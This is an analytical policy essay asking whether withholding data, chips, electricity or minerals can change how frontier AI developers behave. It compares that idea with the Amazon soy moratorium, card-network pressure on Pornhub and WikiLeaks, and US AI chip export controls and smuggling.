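# Can Pressure on Data, Energy and Minerals Govern Frontier AI Developers?

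## What it takes to govern a developer through its inputs

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on others for most of what they use. Authors and web users wrote the text that the models learn from. Other companies make the specialized chips, utilities supply the electricity, and public bodies decide where data centers can be built. The chips and power equipment contain metals mined and refined in a few countries.

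An *input* is anything a developer needs to train or run a model. Whoever controls an input can withhold it, delay it or raise its price. *Leverage* is the ability to change the developer's conduct by doing so.

One reason to want such leverage is the danger that developers themselves describe. In a document filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (reported in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

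### What a developer buys, and who stands in the way

A model begins as a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, the developer runs text, images and other data through the program, and an algorithm adjusts the values until the program predicts the data well. The developer then refines the model and deploys it by running many copies for users.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI development: data, algorithms and compute. *Compute* is the processing power of specialized AI chips, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations. Over the 13 years before the paper, the compute that developers used to train notable models doubled about every six months. One training run takes far more compute than one answer to a user, but developers serve so many users that answering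 them takes most of the total.

Different people can obstruct each input:

- Data: authors, publishers and news organizations own the copyright in much of the text. In the United States they can sue, and developers usually reply that their copying was *fair use*, a doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. Privacy regulators can step in where the data describe real people. The harshest remedy is a *model deletion order*, which obliges a company to destroy a model because it built the model from unlawfully obtained data.
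- Compute: Nvidia designs most of the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, according to Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*. Cloud companies own many of the data centers and rent out capacity. Governments can restrict exports of chips.
- Electricity and sites: a utility has to connect the data center, and agencies have to grant permits for construction, air emissions and water. A local or state government can also declare a *moratorium*, a temporary legal halt on new permits or applications. Some companies avoid the wait for a grid connection through *on-site generation*, which means power plants at or near the data center.
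- Minerals: mines, smelters and refineries sell to component makers, several steps away from any AI developer. Governments can limit exports. Some laws impose *supply-chain disclosure*, a duty to report where materials come from without a duty to stop buying them.

Developers often rent their data centers rather than own them. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not begun by the end of June. A resident who fights a data center, or a utility that refuses to connect it, may therefore be dealing with the developer's landlord, in which case the pressure reaches the developer only through a contract.

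### Paying, waiting, moving or behaving differently

If someone obstructs an input, the developer may simply pay more. A settlement with authors has this effect, and so would the excise tax on data centers that Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

The developer may have to wait. Van de Graaf recounts that in 2022 Ireland's grid operator froze new data center projects, except those that could generate their own power. Or the developer may move the activity to a place where the restriction does not apply, which is called *displacement*. For example, one county turns down a data center and the developer builds it in the next county.

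The remaining possibility is that the developer changes its conduct, and only this is governing in the full sense. Testing before release is one example of conduct people want to change. A developer can test whether a new model helps users build weapons or break into computers, and can hold the model back if the results are bad. But testing takes time, and competitors may not wait. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required US companies to share safety-test results for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 Axios reported that Trump had still not issued a new order, which could require companies to share new models with regulators before release.

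Costs and delays can change a developer's conduct, but only if the developer can avoid them by behaving differently. Singapore, for example, stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and now admits them only under strict efficiency rules, so a company that wants to build there has to design a more efficient building. The rules don't affect whether anyone tests the models inside it. A fee or a flat ban gives the developer even less reason to change, because nothing it does about its models would reduce the fee or end the ban.

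### Why compute is easier to control than data

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, wanted to explain why governments might regulate AI through chips. They compared the inputs on four properties and rated each.

| Property | What it means | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Outsiders can find out who has it | High | Low |
| Excludability | A holder can keep others from using it | High | Medium |
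| Quantifiability | Outsiders can measure how much there is | High | Medium |
| Concentration of supply | Few actors produce it | High | Low |

The ratings for compute follow from its physical nature. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that can cover several football fields, and the builder has to apply for permits and power. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same time. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and it relies on a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuits.

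Data have almost none of these features. Anyone can copy a file at almost no cost, and the owner still has it and may never learn of the copy. Owners rely on copyright, contracts and criminal law to prevent unauthorized copying, but Sastry and colleagues consider those tools far from perfect, especially across borders. They recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, which is just as easy to copy.

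Still, "medium" excludability gives data owners some leverage. A publisher can keep an archive behind a paywall and negotiate over access, but once a developer has copied the archive, the publisher has nothing left to withhold and must go to court.

Despite compute's high ratings, outsiders cannot see everything. A satellite image may show a data center but not which model is running there. To learn that, outsiders need the data center's owner to monitor its customers and report on them, which raises privacy problems.

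### Energy and minerals

Sastry and colleagues do not rate energy or minerals. They discuss electricity mainly because heavy power use helps outsiders find large data centers, and they mention minerals in a remark about China's retaliation against US chip controls.

An economist at the State University of New York has since put much of the supply chain on one scale. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, with which competition authorities measure how far a few suppliers dominate a market. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the market share of supplier *i*, the index is

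HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s<sub>i</sub>*²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud services score 1,410 and the use of frontier models scores about 1,150, though the model figure comes from a single platform that routes requests between models. Scores are much higher further up the supply chain: 4,174 for the fast memory used with AI chips, 6,241 for cobalt refining, 8,100 for rare-earth processing, 9,804 for gallium and 10,000 for ASML's most advanced machines. The mineral scores are based on countries' shares rather than companies' shares.

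A high score shows that someone could cut off supply, but not that the supplier would gain much by raising the price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. If gallium accounted for a thousandth of a chip's cost (an invented figure), doubling its price would raise that cost by a tenth of a percent. Akimitsu concludes that the threat from such a mineral is losing the supply altogether.

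Electricity does not fit on the scale because queues and approvals, rather than anyone's market share, limit its supply. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years to build.

Electricity would probably do well on the four properties above within one district, where a utility can meter a data center or refuse to connect it. But there are thousands of districts, and a developer needs only some of them. The difficulty with minerals is their distance from the developer in the supply chain. A refinery can weigh every kilogram of gallium it sells without knowing which AI company will end up using the chips made with it.

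### Surveillance and denial

Political scientists have studied similar problems between states. Farrell and Newman (2019) call it *weaponized interdependence* when a state uses a network that many countries share to coerce some of them. Such networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where others already are. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did, and leaving had become very hard.

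A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. The state can also deny others use of the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". In a supply chain, a *chokepoint* is a stage that few actors control and that buyers cannot easily bypass.

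A good position in the network does not automatically give a state the power of surveillance or denial. The state also needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that allow it to use that jurisdiction for the purpose in question. The United States and its European allies could together use bank messaging for both surveillance and denial, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could require companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off, so it was limited to surveillance. The theory mostly does not apply to ordinary commodities with many suppliers.

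*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term more broadly, so that any "actor" with the right position can exploit it. By that definition, a cloud company or a large publisher might qualify. A single novelist or a group of neighbors usually would not, because a developer can do without one book or one site. They have to rely on the power of a court or an agency.

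The two effects also depend on each other when the aim is to change conduct. A supplier that threatens to cut off a developer's power unless it tests its models has to know whether the tests took place. Utilities can measure how much power a developer uses, but they cannot see what it does before a release, and most of them would not know what to look for.

### For and against

The strength of input pressure is that it relies on existing laws. Many countries already have laws on copyright, data protection, zoning, air permits and corporate disclosure, so nobody has to wait for a legislature to pass an AI statute. People with no role in making AI policy can use these laws too.

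Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of AI cannot by themselves prevent the worst harms, because thieves could steal a finished model and run copies on hardware too modest for a regulator to notice. Controls on inputs, by contrast, apply before the model exists. Governments already place such controls on nuclear material and on some chemicals that can go into weapons.

However, these laws serve other aims. Copyright protects authors, and a developer that pays for its books has met its obligation whether or not it tests its models. A planning board concerned about noise may be satisfied with a sound wall. The people who bring these cases usually want what the law offers them, so it would be unfair to judge them by a goal they never had.

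Pressure on inputs is also poorly targeted. A halt on data centers affects hospital records as well as frontier models. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that most large data centers held general-purpose hardware rather than AI supercomputers, and advised regulators to leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. The richest developers can also bear higher costs most easily, so pressure meant to restrain the leaders could protect them from smaller rivals.

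The mismatch of aims looks like the more serious problem. Lawmakers can narrow a badly targeted rule by adding a size threshold, but a permit office with no legal authority over AI testing cannot gain that authority by rewording its permits.

### Five questions to ask of each case

How far these objections hold depends on the input and on who controls it. The following questions make the cases comparable.

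1. Can the developer substitute the input? *Substitution* means replacing a blocked input with another source or another kind of input. It is hardest where supply is most concentrated. For electricity and sites, the usual substitute is the same thing in another place.

2. Can the holder withhold it from one developer alone? A cloud company can. SpaceX's prospectus records a contract to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to the newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A copper mine has no comparable power over a single AI company. Singling out one developer has a drawback, though, because its rivals carry on. The AI writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry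 does too.

3. Does withholding take effect within a training cycle? A training cycle is the time that a developer needs to prepare, train and release a model, which is a matter of months. Cancelling a cloud contract can disrupt work within that time. Blocking a power plant that would have opened in five years affects only later models, and the developer has years to make other plans.

4. Can the holder make supply conditional on conduct? *Conditionality* means supplying an input only if the developer meets a stated requirement, such as safety testing. The holder needs the authority to set the requirement and enough information to check it. The developer also has to believe that supply will continue if it complies.

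5. Can a government or enough money override the restriction? An *override* is a government's use of its powers to lift or defeat a restriction on an input. A government that regards AI as a matter of national security may well want to do this. Money can have much the same result if the holder is willing to sell. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, sums that few authors, towns or utilities could hope to match. Those commitments are a weakness too. As Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out, Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. An interruption that drove them away could leave the company owing for capacity that it no longer had the revenue to pay for.

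## Where pressure on suppliers worked before: soybeans and card payments

At least twice, outsiders have changed how an industry behaves by pressuring the few companies it depended on. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign, the main buyers of Amazon soybeans agreed to refuse crops from newly cleared land. In December 2020 the card networks Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the pornography site Pornhub, which took down most of its videos within days. In both cases the target changed its conduct rather than just paying more or waiting longer. The soy agreement fell apart in 2026, so it also shows how this kind of pressure can end.

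### The campaign against Amazon soy

In the early 2000s farmers were clearing Amazon forest to grow soy, much of which went into animal feed. Greenpeace could hardly negotiate with thousands of farmers, so in *Eating up the Amazon* (2006) it focused on three US trading companies, ADM, Bunge and Cargill, which it said were responsible for about 60 percent of the financing of Brazilian soy. In an April 2006 press release, Greenpeace added that the three controlled more than three quarters of Europe's soy-crushing industry.

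Few shoppers had heard of these traders, but they knew McDonald's, which sold chicken in Europe raised on Amazon soy. Greenpeace reasoned that if big retailers refused this chicken, the traders would have to buy soy elsewhere, according to its account in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. McDonald's quickly agreed to change its chicken feed and joined other retailers in pressing the traders. Activists also kept a soy shipment out of a European port, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Cargill replied in May that soy took up little of the Amazon's land. In July, two Brazilian trade associations announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly deforested land. They renewed the ban repeatedly, then extended it indefinitely in 2016.

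The associations' members handled 90 percent of the soy grown in the Amazon, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020). These members also lent farmers money for planting. A farmer who broke the rule therefore risked losing most buyers and an important source of credit, even though farmers had not signed the moratorium.

### How the traders checked compliance

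Soybeans from a cleared forest look like any others, so the traders had to trace the land rather than the beans. A working group of traders, environmental organizations and government agencies did this every year:

1. It commissioned maps of soy fields in the Amazon, concentrating on municipalities with a sizeable amount of soy (in most years, more than 5,000 hectares).
2. It compared new fields with the Brazilian government's satellite record of deforestation. The cutoff date was originally July 2006, and the group later moved it to July 2008.
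3. It used a public register of rural properties, along with field visits, to find out which farm each violation belonged to.
4. It drew up a list of those farms, and the traders had to consult the list before buying.

The rule was easy to apply because it banned all clearing for soy after the cutoff date. Compliance with Brazil's main forest law, the Forest Code, is harder to check because the law lets Amazon landowners clear up to 20 percent of a property, and some owners can make up for past clearing by buying certificates from others.

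### What happened to the forest

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) found that nearly 30 percent of soy expansion in the Amazon directly replaced forest in the two years before the agreement. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 1 percent, although soy had spread over another 1.3 million hectares of the Amazon. In the Cerrado, a neighboring region of savanna and woodland that the agreement did not cover, between 11 and 23 percent of each year's expansion from 2007 to 2013 still replaced native vegetation.

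They also compared how often soy growers obeyed the traders' rule and how often they obeyed the law. In the state of Mato Grosso, at least 627 soy properties cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, but the traders excluded only 115 for breaking their rule. The comparison somewhat overstates how well growers obeyed the moratorium, because the Forest Code covers a whole property and the traders looked only at the part planted with soy.

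These figures don't prove that the moratorium saved forest. Deforestation was already falling before 2006, and the government was tightening enforcement. Farmers might also have planted soy on old pasture while ranchers cleared new forest. Heilmayr and colleagues tried to separate the causes by comparing deforestation before and after 2006, in the Amazon and the Cerrado, and on land suitable and unsuitable for soy. In the Amazon, annual deforestation fell by 0.98 percentage points more on suitable land than on unsuitable land. In the Cerrado, which the moratorium didn't cover, the gap was 0.42 points, so the moratorium cannot explain all of the Amazon's improvement. Using a model that combined the comparisons, they estimated that the moratorium lowered annual deforestation by 0.66 points, plus or minus 0.32.

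That amounts to 35 percent less deforestation than would otherwise have occurred on land suited to soy, or about 18,000 square kilometers of forest saved over ten years. The margin of error is roughly half the estimate. The moratorium accounts for only about a quarter of the total fall in deforestation on such land since 2002.

The more useful finding for other industries is that the effect appeared to depend on enforcement. Within Mato Grosso, there was no significant effect where the working group did not monitor and owners had not registered their properties. Where both were in place, deforestation fell by 1.53 points. *Gaps in adoption and implementation limit the current and potential effectiveness* reports that traders made similar promises about the Cerrado but did not carry them out. Even high compliance does not guarantee an effect. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's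 palm oil sector achieve high compliance* finds that companies largely kept their pledges, but finds little evidence that the pledges saved any additional forest.

### Did the clearing move elsewhere?

Farmers who cannot clear forest for soy may plant it on pasture instead, and the ranchers may then clear forest elsewhere. Trase's *Indirect land-use change deforestation linked to soy threatens prospects for sustainable intensification* (2020) makes this argument. Researchers call this form of displacement leakage.

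Heilmayr's team saw little evidence that the moratorium had pushed deforestation into the nearby Cerrado, according to the Bren School's *Decade-long Amazon Soy Moratorium in Brazil reduced deforestation*. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, reached a less favorable result with a model of the world economy. They estimated that the moratorium prevented 409,000 hectares of clearing between 2011 and 2016, but that extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset 53 percent of that gain and extra clearing abroad offset about another 3 percent.

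The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Villoria and colleagues place the extra clearing largely in parts of the Amazon that the agreement did not effectively cover. Only 10 percent of Brazil's forests lay in municipalities where the committed traders held more than three quarters of the market. The simulation depends on many assumptions about prices and land, but a loss of around half the benefit seems a reasonable estimate, and the moratorium still did some good.

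The moratorium also did not block all the soy it covered. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* reports that in 2018, 882 square kilometers of soy grew on land cleared after the cutoff date. Traders that bought through middlemen often left the moratorium out of those contracts.

### How the agreement ended

The moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law, and many farmers resented it. In 2024 Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, passed a law denying tax breaks and public land to companies that joined such agreements. According to *Inicial ADI 7774* (2025), the petition challenging the law, state deputy Paulo Araújo justified it as a way to make companies in the moratorium "face legal consequences". Brazil's antitrust agency, CADE, meanwhile investigated whether the traders had formed a cartel by refusing to buy from the same farms.

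The Supreme Court first suspended the tax provision, then allowed it to take effect on January 1, 2026 (*ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, 2025). A week before that date, the trade association ABIOVE, whose members include Cargill, ADM and Bunge, gave notice that it was leaving the soy moratorium (Mongabay, *Soy giants drop Amazon no-deforestation pledge as subsidies come under threat*, 2026). Individual companies could have stayed and given up the tax breaks, but by July 2026 none remained on the list of signatories (Mongabay, *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest*, 2026).

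In August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled the pact constitutional and ordered CADE's cases closed (Richter 2026, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*). But it also upheld the state tax laws, so companies may revive the moratorium if they are willing to bear the tax cost. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense (Sá Pessoa 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni 2026) still described the pact as abandoned.

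Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, expect the end of the moratorium to cause 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. Some of them work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which helped run the agreement and have defended it in court. In the first half of 2026, the first months after the agreement ended, deforestation was 38 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation falls to 10-year low in first half of 2026* (2026). Six months is too short to test a ten-year forecast, and government enforcement also affects deforestation.

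### Visa, Mastercard and Pornhub

To accept cards, a website needs a bank or payment processor to connect it to the card networks. Visa and Mastercard write the rules for those banks. If either network objects to a site, the bank has to drop it or risk penalties, and the site cannot simply change banks.

On December 4, 2020, the *New York Times* published Nicholas Kristof's column "The Children of Pornhub." Pornhub let anyone upload videos, and Kristof described people who had found on the site recordings of their abuse as children. Viewers could download the videos, so copies came back after the site removed them. Kristof asked Pornhub to accept uploads only from verified users, stop downloads and moderate more. He also questioned why card companies did business with the site.

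Visa and Mastercard both said they were investigating. On December 8 Pornhub restricted uploads to verified users and ended most downloads. Two days later Mastercard cut the site off, saying it had confirmed unlawful material there, and Visa suspended payments while it continued to investigate. On December 14 Pornhub took down the videos that unverified users had already uploaded. The number of videos fell from about 13.5 million to 4.7 million, and then to about 2.9 million, according to the technology outlet Motherboard.

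The payments probably weren't the only reason. The column had also caused a public scandal, and Pornhub earned much of its money from advertising rather than from card payments. But when PayPal stopped serving the site in November 2019, Pornhub still let anyone upload videos. It could switch to other payment services, but hardly any online business can replace both Visa and Mastercard.

The networks did not let Pornhub back after the deletion, so it got little in return for complying. But Mastercard turned the demand into a general rule. Since October 2021 it has required banks that serve adult sites to make sure the sites verify the age and identity of the people who upload or appear in videos. This is conditionality as the first section defines it, and it applies even to sites that have had no newspaper coverage.

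### Steam and itch.io

Five years later, campaigners used the same kind of pressure against lawful fiction. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualization of women and girls, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. Within days Valve, which runs Steam, the largest PC game store, banned content that might violate the rules of its payment processors and card networks, and then removed many adult games. The smaller store itch.io hid all of its roughly 20,000 adult works from search while it reviewed them. Some of their creators had written lawfully about sexuality or abuse.

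It was hard to find out who had made the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction. Valve replied that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could harm the network's brand, and that Mastercard had declined to speak to Valve directly. A developer whose game disappeared could complain to the store, but the store was guessing what its processor would accept, and the processor was guessing what the network would accept, so each had a reason to remove too much. itch.io began relisting free adult works about a week later, because those needed no payment processing.

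### WikiLeaks, which survived

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. American politicians condemned it, and by the end of December PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America had stopped handling its donations, though no court had ordered them to. In October 2011 WikiLeaks said the blockade had cut its revenue by 95 percent, and it temporarily suspended publication to raise money.

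WikiLeaks then found other ways to receive donations. Supporters sent bitcoin and bank transfers, and a new US foundation collected card donations on its behalf from 2012. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume processing payments. WikiLeaks was still publishing in 2016, when it released emails from the Democratic Party.

The blockade hurt WikiLeaks, but publishing files costs little, and sympathizers had already copied the cables to hundreds of other sites. The payment companies also had no rule that WikiLeaks could satisfy while continuing its work, whereas Pornhub could delete unverified videos and still run a pornography site.

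### Who gave them the right?

Mauro Mendes, the governor of Mato Grosso, called the traders' exit a "victory" and said the Forest Code would now be the benchmark, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). In that code, elected lawmakers had decided how much forest a landowner may clear, and a group of companies and activists had then imposed a stricter limit.

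One reply is that nobody has to buy soy from a farm they disapprove of. Justice Flávio Dino, whose opinion led the Supreme Court's ruling, took the view that private parties may agree on purchases according to their own policies. This argument is stronger for one supermarket than for traders that together buy 90 percent of a region's crop, because the farmers they refuse have few other customers. The traders' combined market share made the moratorium effective, but it also makes the moratorium harder to defend as ordinary freedom of contract.

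A better defense is that the rule cost farmers little. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the moratorium's area. Soy farmers in the Amazon could still legally clear only about 60,000 hectares of forest on their farms, less than 1 percent of the area planted with soy. In *Reviver a Moratória da Soja*, de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026) add that CADE's action wrongly implied that only the state is responsible for protecting the environment.

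The card networks' conduct is harder to defend than the soy working group's. The working group applied one known rule and included government agencies, while Valve could not get an answer from Mastercard. Pornhub's performers lost income, although most had done nothing wrong. Pornhub also complained that it was treated worse than Facebook, which no card network threatened to cut off. Over three years, Facebook had reported 84 million cases of child abuse material on its own platform, while the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had reported 118 on Pornhub. These counts aren't comparable, because Facebook searched its whole platform and the charity did not search all of Pornhub.

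Supporters of the card networks answer that a company should not process payments for crimes, and may be liable if it does. In 2022 a federal judge in California allowed part of a victim's lawsuit against Visa to proceed. This argument is a good reason to act against recordings of abuse, but it doesn't justify removing legal games. A published rule with a right of appeal would have made it easier to treat the two differently.

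### The conditions for success

Gibbs and colleagues attributed the soy moratorium's success to a small number of buyers, simple requirements, transparent monitoring, and support from government and environmental groups. Most of these conditions were also present in the Pornhub case.

| | Amazon soy | Pornhub | WikiLeaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediaries | Traders with 90% of the market | Visa and Mastercard | Card networks, PayPal and banks |
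| Ways around them | Few | Few for card payments | Bitcoin, transfers, a foundation |
| What outsiders could trace | Fields, by satellite | Videos, by uploader | Files, but copies were everywhere |
| Demand | No soy on newly cleared land | No unverified videos | None it could meet and keep publishing |
| Cost to the intermediary | Low until 2026 | Low | Low |

The cost to the intermediary may be the easiest condition to overlook. Soy traders could refuse soy from newly cleared land because there was plenty of old pasture to plant, and Amazon soy production more than tripled between 2006 and 2019. When Mato Grosso used its tax system to make participation in the moratorium expensive, without banning anything, companies that had honored it for almost twenty years left within weeks. They did not return after the court later approved the moratorium.

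Both successful cases also do well on the other questions from the first section. Farmers and Pornhub had no good substitute for what they stood to lose, and the intermediaries could single out one farm or one website. Pressure also worked fast enough to matter for a training cycle. The traders gave in about three months after Greenpeace's report, and Pornhub purged its videos ten days after the column.

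Pressuring a frontier developer would be harder for its suppliers than pressuring Pornhub was for Visa. Pornhub was a negligible customer for a card network, but a landlord that cut off Anthropic would lose a very large tenant. A supplier would also need access to the developer's records, or an inspector both sides trusted, to check its safety testing.

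## Controls on AI chips as the standard of comparison

Of the inputs to AI, advanced chips offer the leverage closest to what Visa and Mastercard had over Pornhub. The US government has used that leverage since 2022 to limit what Chinese companies can buy. These controls are the most developed case of pressure on an input to AI, so they are a useful comparison for lawsuits, permits and mineral rules.

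### Five stages of an AI chip

An AI chip contains one or more logic dies, which are pieces of silicon that do arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory beside them. Most stages of production have very few suppliers.

1. Lithography machines: the finest circuits need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is their only maker. The Netherlands does not let ASML sell them to China. Chinese factories can get fairly far with older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slow and expensive.
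2. Fabrication: a factory turns silicon wafers into logic dies. Three companies (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) work at the most advanced level, though TSMC dominates. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, China's best manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. TSMC manages 224 million.
3. Memory: high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, feeds data to the logic die. Three companies supply most of it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Chinese company CXMT has started production, but Chinese HBM is about two generations behind.
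4. Packaging: the logic dies and memory have to sit on a base with thousands of tiny wires between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two logic dies and eight stacks of memory in this way. TSMC does most of this work too, although Intel and a few packaging specialists offer alternatives.
5. Design: Nvidia leads, but AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei also design AI chips. Analysts compare them by converting everything into H100s, after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia's expected total for the whole year is 23 million.

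A developer that switches from Nvidia to Google therefore changes its designer but still depends on TSMC and ASML.

The United States does not make the lithography machines or most of the chips, but its foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such technology or software. The rule therefore gives the US government the legal jurisdiction that Farrell and Newman consider necessary for using a network to coerce others.

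### Export controls from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began to require licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China. To decide which chips count as advanced, it uses a score that is now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

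Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose slower connections kept them outside the rule. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on performance relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but runs finished models well because it has plenty of fast memory. Despite the two rules, about one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them cut-down versions, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

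Policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip sales worldwide, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a license for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. In July it agreed to allow sales again, but by then Beijing did not want Chinese companies to buy the chip.

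In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200, an upgraded H100 that scores more than three times the 2022 limit. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters at the time mainly used chips of the H200's generation. But Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying any, and sales were slow. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026.

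### The rules now in force

Until recently, it was also generally legal for Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in other countries. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, probably China's most capable model. The release drew attention to this loophole, and by August a US agency was studying how Chinese companies used it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

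A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Data centers that already provide this much must obtain a license within 90 days to continue.
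- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a license, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many chips would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the limit applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

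The effect was quick. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks put loans for related projects on hold. They also point out that a gap remains, because a Chinese company may still build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Smuggling

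Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the volume of chip smuggling in two ways. The first uses evidence of diverted exports. It adds up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sold.

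Together the two methods give an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other evidence fits this range. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues believe that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling.

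Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of such diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first such acknowledgment. Huang blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build servers and sell them to data centers and cloud companies.

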